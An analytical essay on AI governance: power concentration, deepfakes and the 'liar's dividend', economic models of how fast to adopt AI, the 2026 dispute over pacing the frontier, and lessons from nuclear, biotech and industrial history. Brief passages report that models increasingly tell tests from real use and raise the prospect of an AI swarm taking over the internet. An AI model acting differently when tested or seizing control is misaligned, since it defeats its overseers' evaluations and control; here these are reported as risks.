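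Competition is the most natural reason to doubt both versions. Rival firms limit one another's profits, rival states limit one another's ambitions, and a coup plotter whose opponents have equally good AI has no great advantage. This is a good argument against the rise of a single all-powerful company as long as several developers stay close in capability. Competition does much less to protect ordinary people's influence, because it also drives their replacement by AI. A firm that keeps expensive staff loses customers to rivals that use AI instead, and a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. Twenty firms could compete fiercely and still employ hardly anyone. Foreign rivals also seldom prevent a coup at home, and one developer's small lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research.

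Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, as if a whole society would slide towards disaster without organised opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change direction. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

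Jedlička is right that nothing about the process is inevitable, and any forecast that leaves out strikes, elections and bans is incomplete. But opposition needs some means of succeeding. Strikers win because employers need them back, and mass protests often succeed when the police stop obeying orders. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the direction of change, these methods will become less effective over time, so resistance is more likely to succeed if it starts early. Jedlička doesn't expect a peaceful outcome either. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a "social singularity", a sudden break in society.

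### Trust: when genuine evidence loses weight

Anyone who opposes a government or a company also needs to be able to prove what it did. Recordings have been good evidence because they used to be hard to fake. If convincing fakes become common, they harm the people who believe them and also weaken genuine recordings as evidence, which can happen even when the fakes fool nobody.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how. Let *p* be the share of clips that are genuine, *g* the chance that a genuine clip looks real, and *f* the chance that a fake looks real. After seeing a clip that looks real, a sensible viewer's belief that it is genuine should be:

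belief = *g* × *p* ÷ [*g* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)]

When fakes are easy to spot, *f* is close to zero and the belief is close to 100%, however many fakes there are. When nobody can tell fake clips from genuine ones, *g* and *f* are equal and cancel out, so the belief equals *p*. The viewer should then be 99% sure that a clip is genuine if 1% of clips are fake, but only 80% sure if 20% are fake, even though the genuine clips are the same.

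A fall from 99% to 80% in the probability that a clip is real multiplies the odds that it is fake by about 25, from 1:99 to 1:4. It can also push confidence below the level someone needs to act. An editor who insists on being 95% sure before accusing a minister of bribery could publish on the strength of the clip alone at 99%, but would need more evidence at 80%.

As the public learns about deep fakes, which are realistic AI-made video and audio, a guilty person who faces a genuine recording can more believably call it fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this effect the "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article. The liar doesn't have to make a fake or know how to, because other people's fakes create the doubt. Chesney and Citron recognized that each warning about false videos therefore also helps people who want to deny true ones.

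The number of fakes people expect can therefore matter as much as the real number. Jedlička cites the sociologists' example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and all withdraw their money. Similarly, if only 1% of clips are fake but viewers believe 20% are, they will give genuine clips too little weight. The chain therefore depends on fakes being common, or people thinking they are, and on viewers having nothing to go on except the clip.

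That last assumption is the easiest to dispute. Anyone can forge a typed letter, yet businesses and courts have used letters for generations because readers ask who sent them. Viewers can judge video by its source too. If a newspaper checks its footage and keeps its own rate of fakes at 1%, its readers can remain 99% sure that a video it publishes is real, even if the rate elsewhere rises to 20%. Technology can help by recording provenance, the history of where a file came from. For example, a camera can add a cryptographic signature to each recording, which lets anyone check that the file hasn't changed since.

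These remedies probably work well for courts, banks and large news organisations. They help much less with a bystander who films a beating on a cheap phone, because she has no reputation and her phone may not sign recordings. Once most honest organisations sign their recordings, unsigned ones look more suspicious. A signature also can't show that the scene wasn't staged. And reputation only settles an argument among people who agree on which sources are reputable, and people in divided societies often don't.

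Software that detects fakes has a similar weakness. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 clips are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine clips. It passes 760 genuine clips and 20 fakes, so a clip that passes is about 97% likely to be genuine. But it also flags 40 genuine clips along with 180 fakes, so nearly a fifth of the clips it flags are genuine, and anyone who appears in those 40 can cite the detector's result to claim the clip is fake. Experiments are needed to measure how much trust people actually lose in this way, since real viewers don't apply Bayes' rule and may be too trusting or too suspicious to begin with.

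### How the three chains reinforce one another

The usual replies to each chain assume that the other parts of society still work. If automation cuts labour's share of income, voters can demand taxes on the owners of machines. If a government ignores its voters, journalists can expose it and workers can strike. If fakes spread, trusted institutions can verify what is true. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these checks and balances would hold, because AI could weaken the economic, political and cultural checks at the same time. For example, owners who take a larger share of income have more money to spend on lobbying and media, and a state that depends on their taxes has less reason to restrain them.

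Trust matters to both of the other chains. Voters who can't agree on whether a leaked recording is real will find it hard to unite against the official in it, and a group that has seized power can dismiss footage of its violence as fabricated. Job losses can also damage trust. Reputable news depends on paid reporters who check what strangers send in, and a newsroom that replaces them with AI to save money may lose the ability to do the checking that would have set it apart from less reliable sources.

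*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes another way that changes in labour can shift power, through the loss of skill. AI produces work that looks competent, so managers conclude that it has replaced the skill needed to do it. They hire fewer beginners and depend more on outside AI suppliers. Fewer people then learn the trade well enough to notice errors or manage without the supplier, and power shifts to whoever owns the AI.

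Rohde relies partly on a 2025 trial by METR, an independent AI evaluator, in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. AI systems have since become far better at programming, so this evidence is dated, and believing that AI can do the work is now less often a mistake. But the argument about beginners doesn't depend on that mistake. A firm that stops training juniors will eventually run short of seniors, and the better the AI is, the less reason any single firm has to pay for training that might benefit a competitor.

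An early harm can also provoke a response that prevents later ones. Sudden mass unemployment would anger many people while they still had votes and most of the economy still needed them, which might lead to taxes, job protections or limits on AI before later harms arrived. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose "perfect storm" scenario has manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms combining to cause an eventual collapse, compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. Jedlička objects that societies, unlike the frog, notice when their conditions change. Whether they notice soon enough depends partly on how fast the change is. A slow decline gives people more time to adapt but fewer obvious moments to object, while a fast one is hard to ignore but leaves little time to act.

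## Deciding how cautious to be before the evidence is in

A society that waits until it can see a harm clearly may find the harm hard to undo. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they understand too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and daily habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

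Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this dilemma. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse, and to look hard for signs that they had made a mistake.

The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The problem is worse than usual for AI because its abilities improve faster than evidence about its risks arrives. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

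*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, recommends that governments build regulatory capacity now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. This is sensible, and Collingridge would probably have agreed, but it leaves open how fast the technology should spread in the meantime. Two economic models address that question.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may be hard to remove

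Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the more capable it is, the more harm a disaster would do. If disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Each year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

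A sector should switch to the new technology when

extra output now > *d* × *s* × *L*

Here *d* is the chance of a disaster this year, *s* is the chance that the sector would then be stuck with the technology, and *L* is today's value of everything society would lose as a result.

In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the best policy takes about 40 years to bring it to every sector. If it improves by 3.8% a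 year, the best policy takes almost 60 years.

A better technology can take longer to spread because its harms grow faster too. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% annually is worth 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about $71 today. If the loss grows by 3.8%, it is worth $500. The safest sectors switch sooner to the better technology, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones have to wait much longer.

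The $500 figure depends on a gap of 0.2 percentage points between two numbers that nobody knows that precisely, so 60 years is not a serious recommendation. The case for going gradually is more robust, because it requires only some chance of lasting harm and some prospect of learning more. If the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, the odd result about speed no longer holds, and a faster-growing technology should spread faster.

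Without regulation, firms adopt AI too early because they ignore some of the harm to others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax would slow every sector without changing the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors can adopt freely while high-risk ones must wait.

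The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mostly from use, they learn little by waiting, and it would be better to try the technology in a few sectors first, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. In a rival model by the economist Joshua Gans, making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That is persuasive for harms that a court can measure and a company can afford, but liability does little to prevent a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

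### Trading growth against extinction

Liability doesn't help if AI causes human extinction, because no one would be left to sue. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest case, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in US history, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

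Society should keep using the AI as long as

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States, where economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. The gamble is therefore worth taking at first. But as people get richer they have more to lose, so the left-hand side rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

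How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a parameter called γ (gamma):

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling of 7 in Jones's units. It equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. The average American already has 6, so even infinite wealth would add only one unit, and it makes little sense to risk everyone's life for that.

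The acceptable risk thus falls from one in three to about one in 25, although nothing about the AI has changed. More research on AI would not settle which value of γ is right. Jones prefers values above 1, partly because with γ at 1, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in his model in return for infinite consumption.

The yearly risk also matters a lot. If it is 2%, the right-hand side drops to 5, which is already below 6, so society should not start at all for any of the three values of γ. Expert estimates of the risk from AI differ by much more than a factor of two.

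In Jones's model, the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. In a fuller version with γ at 2, society should accept a one-off extinction risk of about 5% for 10% growth, but 29% if AI also halves the death rate. This is because the value of consumption has a ceiling that doesn't limit the value of longer life. However, the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is far worse, because it would also end everything that later generations might do, so they should accept less risk than Jones calculates.

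In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice". He objects to treating the risk as fixed because developers and governments can change the odds. Jones agrees that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. The decision then depends mainly on how much safer each year of delay would make AI, which neither model includes.

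Fry's more basic objection, in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), is that nobody can calculate the probability of some AI harms. If so, a government can still use these models to see what a decision depends on, but not to calculate how cautious to be.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society will have much more time to respond than such scenarios suggest. Both contributed to the Safety Report, but in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they are much less worried about sudden catastrophe. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and the slow process of reorganising work around those products. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs in them. Narayanan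 and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulation is strict.

They therefore prefer resilience to restriction. A resilient society can absorb attacks and failures, for instance because it has strong cyber defences and finds out about accidents quickly. They argue that limiting who can build advanced AI would concentrate it in a few companies and leave everyone more vulnerable if one of those companies failed.

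The adoption figures for 2026 seem to contradict them. Bengio and colleagues found that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems in February. The total has since passed a billion. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, although the share is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

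Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in their essay that a count of users shows how many people have tried a product but not how much they rely on it. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve one email a week counts as much as someone whose firm has rebuilt its accounts department around AI. A chatbot is also much cheaper to try than a personal computer was. User numbers can therefore rise sharply while hospitals and ministries change slowly.

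The evidence on capabilities is harder to reconcile with the premise that AI spreads slowly through society. The best systems can now finish far longer software tasks than they could in February, and in November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Slow diffusion offers little protection against this speedup, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. The July break-in at Hugging Face also did not depend on how far the company had adopted AI. The premise still looks reasonable for most of the economy, but not for AI research or cyberattacks.

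Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded part of this. In November 2025, they published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* with members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes rapid AI self-improvement seriously. Both groups agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for companies secretly making rapid, self-accelerating progress. They still disagreed about how likely such AI was to arrive soon.

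### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

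In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, waiting had become worthwhile because people could learn from it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

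On 30 November Amodei outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit the model to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to help improve its successors. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

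Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Acemoglu and Lensman describe this problem, in which a company that waits bears most of the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Amodei said the training delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

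Even the longer wait would probably gain much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent, but they would have to be badly wrong for the wait to gain the year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland supports the wait as a first step, but he would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China.

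David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In October he had criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). He has a point, because more start-ups will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, and laws, once established, can be as hard to change as technologies.

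His charge fits the waiting period less well. Only significantly stronger models would have to wait, so the burden would fall mainly on the leading companies, and smaller ones could catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have obeyed the rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted gentle regulation would normally ask for protection from both.

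Self-interest may still play a part. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's proposed law would partly address that objection by letting a government agency lengthen the wait. Until such a law passes, Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary experiment that the company can end at any time.

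## What nuclear, biological and industrial history can show

No one can observe the next ten years both with and without a slowdown in AI, so people on both sides of the dispute over how fast to develop it argue from earlier technologies, most often the atomic bomb. The strength of such an argument depends on who chose the example and why, and on whether AI shares the features that determined its outcome.

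### The nuclear analogy in 43 studies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that paired AI with terms such as "arms control", then checked the reference lists of what she found. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out those that made no recommendations about AI or that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with nuclear history or theory.

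These rules suit her purpose of collecting lessons, but they bias the sample. Someone who thinks nuclear history has little to teach about AI is unlikely to write a detailed study of it that ends in advice about AI. The 43 works are therefore good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but not of how often it is right.

Hatz sorts these works into four problem areas. Some study the early years, when physicists could foresee a bomb that nobody had built. Others examine strategy between rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), for example, adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state dares to seek dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. A third group proposes international institutions, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the most recent group applies safety rules from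 nuclear power to AI. Hatz finds the work on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic. The idea of an "IAEA for AI" meets more criticism, because the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules and because software is much harder to inspect than uranium.

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology mostly cite similar stakes, since both came from scientific breakthroughs, matter to great powers, and could do harm on a global scale. The differences they cite mostly concern control. AI is software, private companies lead its development, it moves faster, and there is no shared sense of danger like the one after Hiroshima. Even writers who find the comparison useful therefore tend to think that harm from AI would have to be prevented in different ways.

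Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even if the technologies are not closely similar. People can use it to borrow concepts, to warn against policies that fail, and to make radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. Stafford and colleagues (2022), for example, borrowed concepts by combining the theory of arms races with the theory of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

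She is right about concepts, which do no harm if someone then tests them against AI. The claim about warnings is weaker. A policy that failed in 1946 may have failed for reasons specific to that time, in which case its failure is no better a guide to AI than a success would have been. One has to examine the cases themselves to find out why they failed.

### Szilárd's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to think about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He patented the idea the next year and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the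 patent for the money.

At the end of 1938, chemists in Germany split the uranium nucleus. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended largely on how many new neutrons each split released. Szilárd, by this time in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep the work quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being careful, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilárd by assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

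The plan still nearly succeeded, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. In March 1939 Fermi gave way to the majority and held back Columbia's papers. Szilárd's friends then cabled colleagues abroad to propose a compromise in which physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Two prominent British physicists and a laboratory in Washington agreed. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. It had already published the news that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and a misleading press release had convinced it that the Americans were leaking similar results. It also feared losing the credit, and with it the money for further research. On 22 April it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and official research began in both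 countries.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The researcher Katja Grace, however, concludes in a case study summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015) that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because the project was far behind for other reasons.

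Joliot faced much the same problem as an AI company that considers slowing down alone. Agreement should have been far easier in 1939, when only two groups in the world were doing the crucial experiment, but the plan for secrecy failed because one of them refused. AI companies have a commercial motive for secrecy that Joliot lacked, but it is a motive to keep secrets from regulators as well as rivals.

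Secrecy may not stop rivals from finding out about a project. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Soviet spies sent home perhaps 10,000 pages and sped up the Soviet bomb by an estimated one to two years. Soviet physicists also noticed that famous names had disappeared from the journals and guessed that the Americans were building a bomb. Ord estimates that key ideas in AI would leak within about two months to two years, even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. He infers that developers can't leave safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because they would have almost no lead left in which to do it.

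### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a panel that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb, because the panel did not trust inspections alone. Before Hiroshima the idea would have sounded naive, but it became official policy. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the arrangement failed, no country would have a large head start in building bombs.

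Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan relied on "denaturing" uranium so that power stations could use it but bomb-makers couldn't. Scientists then believed this was possible, but it is not. The safeguards on openly released AI models raise a similar concern because, as Klyman and Piliero note, they are cheap and easy to remove.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June, made it tougher. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning the bomb first, destroying existing ones within three months, and only then discussing how to check compliance. According to the Department of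 Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

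The Baruch Plan probably never had a chance. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb (quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). Zaidi and Dafoe think there were enough causes of failure to sink the plan several times over. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

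Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work is included in Hatz's review, argue that the quarrel over who goes first applies well to AI. A government in the lead would have to slow down before it could be sure that its rival had done so, and the rival would see any freeze as a way to lock in that lead. They add that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

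Other conditions have changed, mostly for the worse. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, and hardly any business depended on uranium, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and much of the economy uses them. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did and have less directly opposed interests.

The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent for people who expect a visible AI disaster to make governments act sensibly. The talks failed within a year and a half, even though atomic bombs had already destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The evidence better supports the more modest lesson in Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, such as the IAEA began to provide after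 1957.

### Advanced chips as fissile material

Enforcement of nuclear agreements targets fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction, and many proposals for AI would target advanced chips. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which borrows its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", member states would regulate their own most capable AI, share its benefits widely and deny chips to countries that stayed out. Sastry and colleagues (2024) favour chips because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Baker (2023) thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty need not be harder than it was for past nuclear treaties, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early.

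The comparison fails in several ways, some of which its supporters point out. Chips emit no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find. More importantly, a bomb uses up its material, while the same chips can train one model after another. The American uranium bomb needed about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and a second bomb needed another 10, so limiting uranium limited the number of bombs. Sastry and colleagues add that finished models can be copied, which has no direct parallel in nuclear technology. They recommend adapting the logic of input control without treating chips as a kind of uranium.

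Even uranium could not be controlled for long. Ord reports that the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the Second World War. Low-grade ore was too plentiful for that control to last, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Control of chips may last longer because the skill to make them is scarce. Chip limits also remain partly effective after a model leaks, because running thousands of copies takes a great many chips.

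### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the 1970s biologists agreed to restrain their own research, which physicists had failed to do in 1939. Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after a colleague telephoned in alarm. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to hold off from two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The first kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would give them DNA from animal viruses.

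The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter rules for experiments judged to be riskier. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines for the researchers it funded. It relaxed them a few years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

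AI researchers admire this story so much that in 2017 they held their own conference at Asilomar and drew up 23 principles. The two cases are similar in some ways, since the warning came from inside the field before any disaster and the materials were too ordinary to lock away. But recombinant DNA research was then done in a fairly small number of academic laboratories, many of which depended on the same public funders. Nobody had a product on sale, and the full pause lasted about seven months. When an open letter asked AI developers for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading companies stopped. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the weakened bacteria, which were still good for research, because a weakened model is usually just a worse product.

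Asilomar's effect is hard to judge. No epidemic followed, but that could be because the precautions worked or because the danger had always been small, as many biologists later came to think. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting while it was building a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Asilomar is therefore a decent precedent for preventing accidents among people who want to prevent them, but closer to a warning where misuse is the concern.

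### Industrialisation and Engels' pause

The history of nuclear and biological technology offers little guidance on how AI may affect wages. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) therefore compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks and with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, which seems more sensible than using one analogy for both.

British workers waited a long time to gain from the new machines. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, names the delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the 120 years, output per worker grew to about 2.8 times its starting level and real wages to about 2.5 times, but someone who started work in 1790 would probably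 have stopped working before most of the wage growth came.

In Allen's model, the pause and the recovery have the same cause. New machinery made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners invested much of their profit in more machinery. After the middle of the century, there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output.

The figures are in dispute. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, finds that Allen's method, correctly applied, gives a rise in output per worker of 39%. He also notes that the 12% comes from an older wage index, and that Allen's own cost-of-living figures imply 18%. Two other teams put wage growth much higher:

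| Source of the wage estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Rise in output per worker (Crafts's correction) |
|---|---|---|
| Older index, quoted by Allen | 12% | 39% |
| Same pay, Allen's own cost of living | 18% | 39% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) | 35% | 39% |
| Clark (2010) | 46.5% | 39% |

In the last two rows, the pause more or less disappears. Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates, so some lag probably occurred. But Crafts disagrees with Allen about what it meant. In Allen's data, labour's share of national income fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860. Crafts, using the same pay figures, has it rising to 60.2%.

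The difference comes from which prices are compared with workers' pay. Living standards are measured against the price of what workers bought, such as food and rent, while their share of national income is measured against the price of what the country produced, including cotton cloth, which was rapidly getting cheaper. Crafts, who had better figures than Allen for the second comparison, argues that workers kept their share of national income and that profits grew at the expense of landowners. He concludes that economists who want a historical example of machines badly damaging labour's share "must look elsewhere".

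If Crafts is right, workers' living standards can lag behind output even when their share of income does not fall, because the things that get cheaper are not what they spend most on. AI could easily repeat that pattern by making software and legal drafting nearly free while doing little to lower rent.

Population growth also makes it harder to judge how the machines affected wages. Britain's population grew about three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as it had before, and Crafts estimates that in earlier times the extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter. The machines may therefore be part of the reason wages rose at all.

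Industrialisation matches AI better than the bomb does in its breadth and private ownership, but it differs in speed. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam did little for productivity until after 1830, and output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between those dates. If AI displaces workers at all, it could do so well within one working life. That might make the pause shorter or much more severe, and current employment figures are better evidence on this than records from 1840.

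### How much a handful of cases can prove

Set side by side, the cases each resemble AI in some respects and fail in others:

| | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | Industrialisation | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical materials** | Uranium and enormous plants | Ordinary laboratory supplies | Coal, iron and machinery | Advanced chips, but the finished model is a file |
| **Control** | Scientists at first, then states | Universities and public funders | Private owners | Mostly private companies |
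| **Visible disaster** | Two cities destroyed | None | Slow and widespread misery | Nothing comparable to Hiroshima |
| **Speed of spread** | Second country within about four years | Many laboratories within a few years | Decades | Over a billion users about four years after ChatGPT |
| **Breadth of use** | Weapons, later some electricity | Research, medicine, farming | Most of the economy | Most of the economy |

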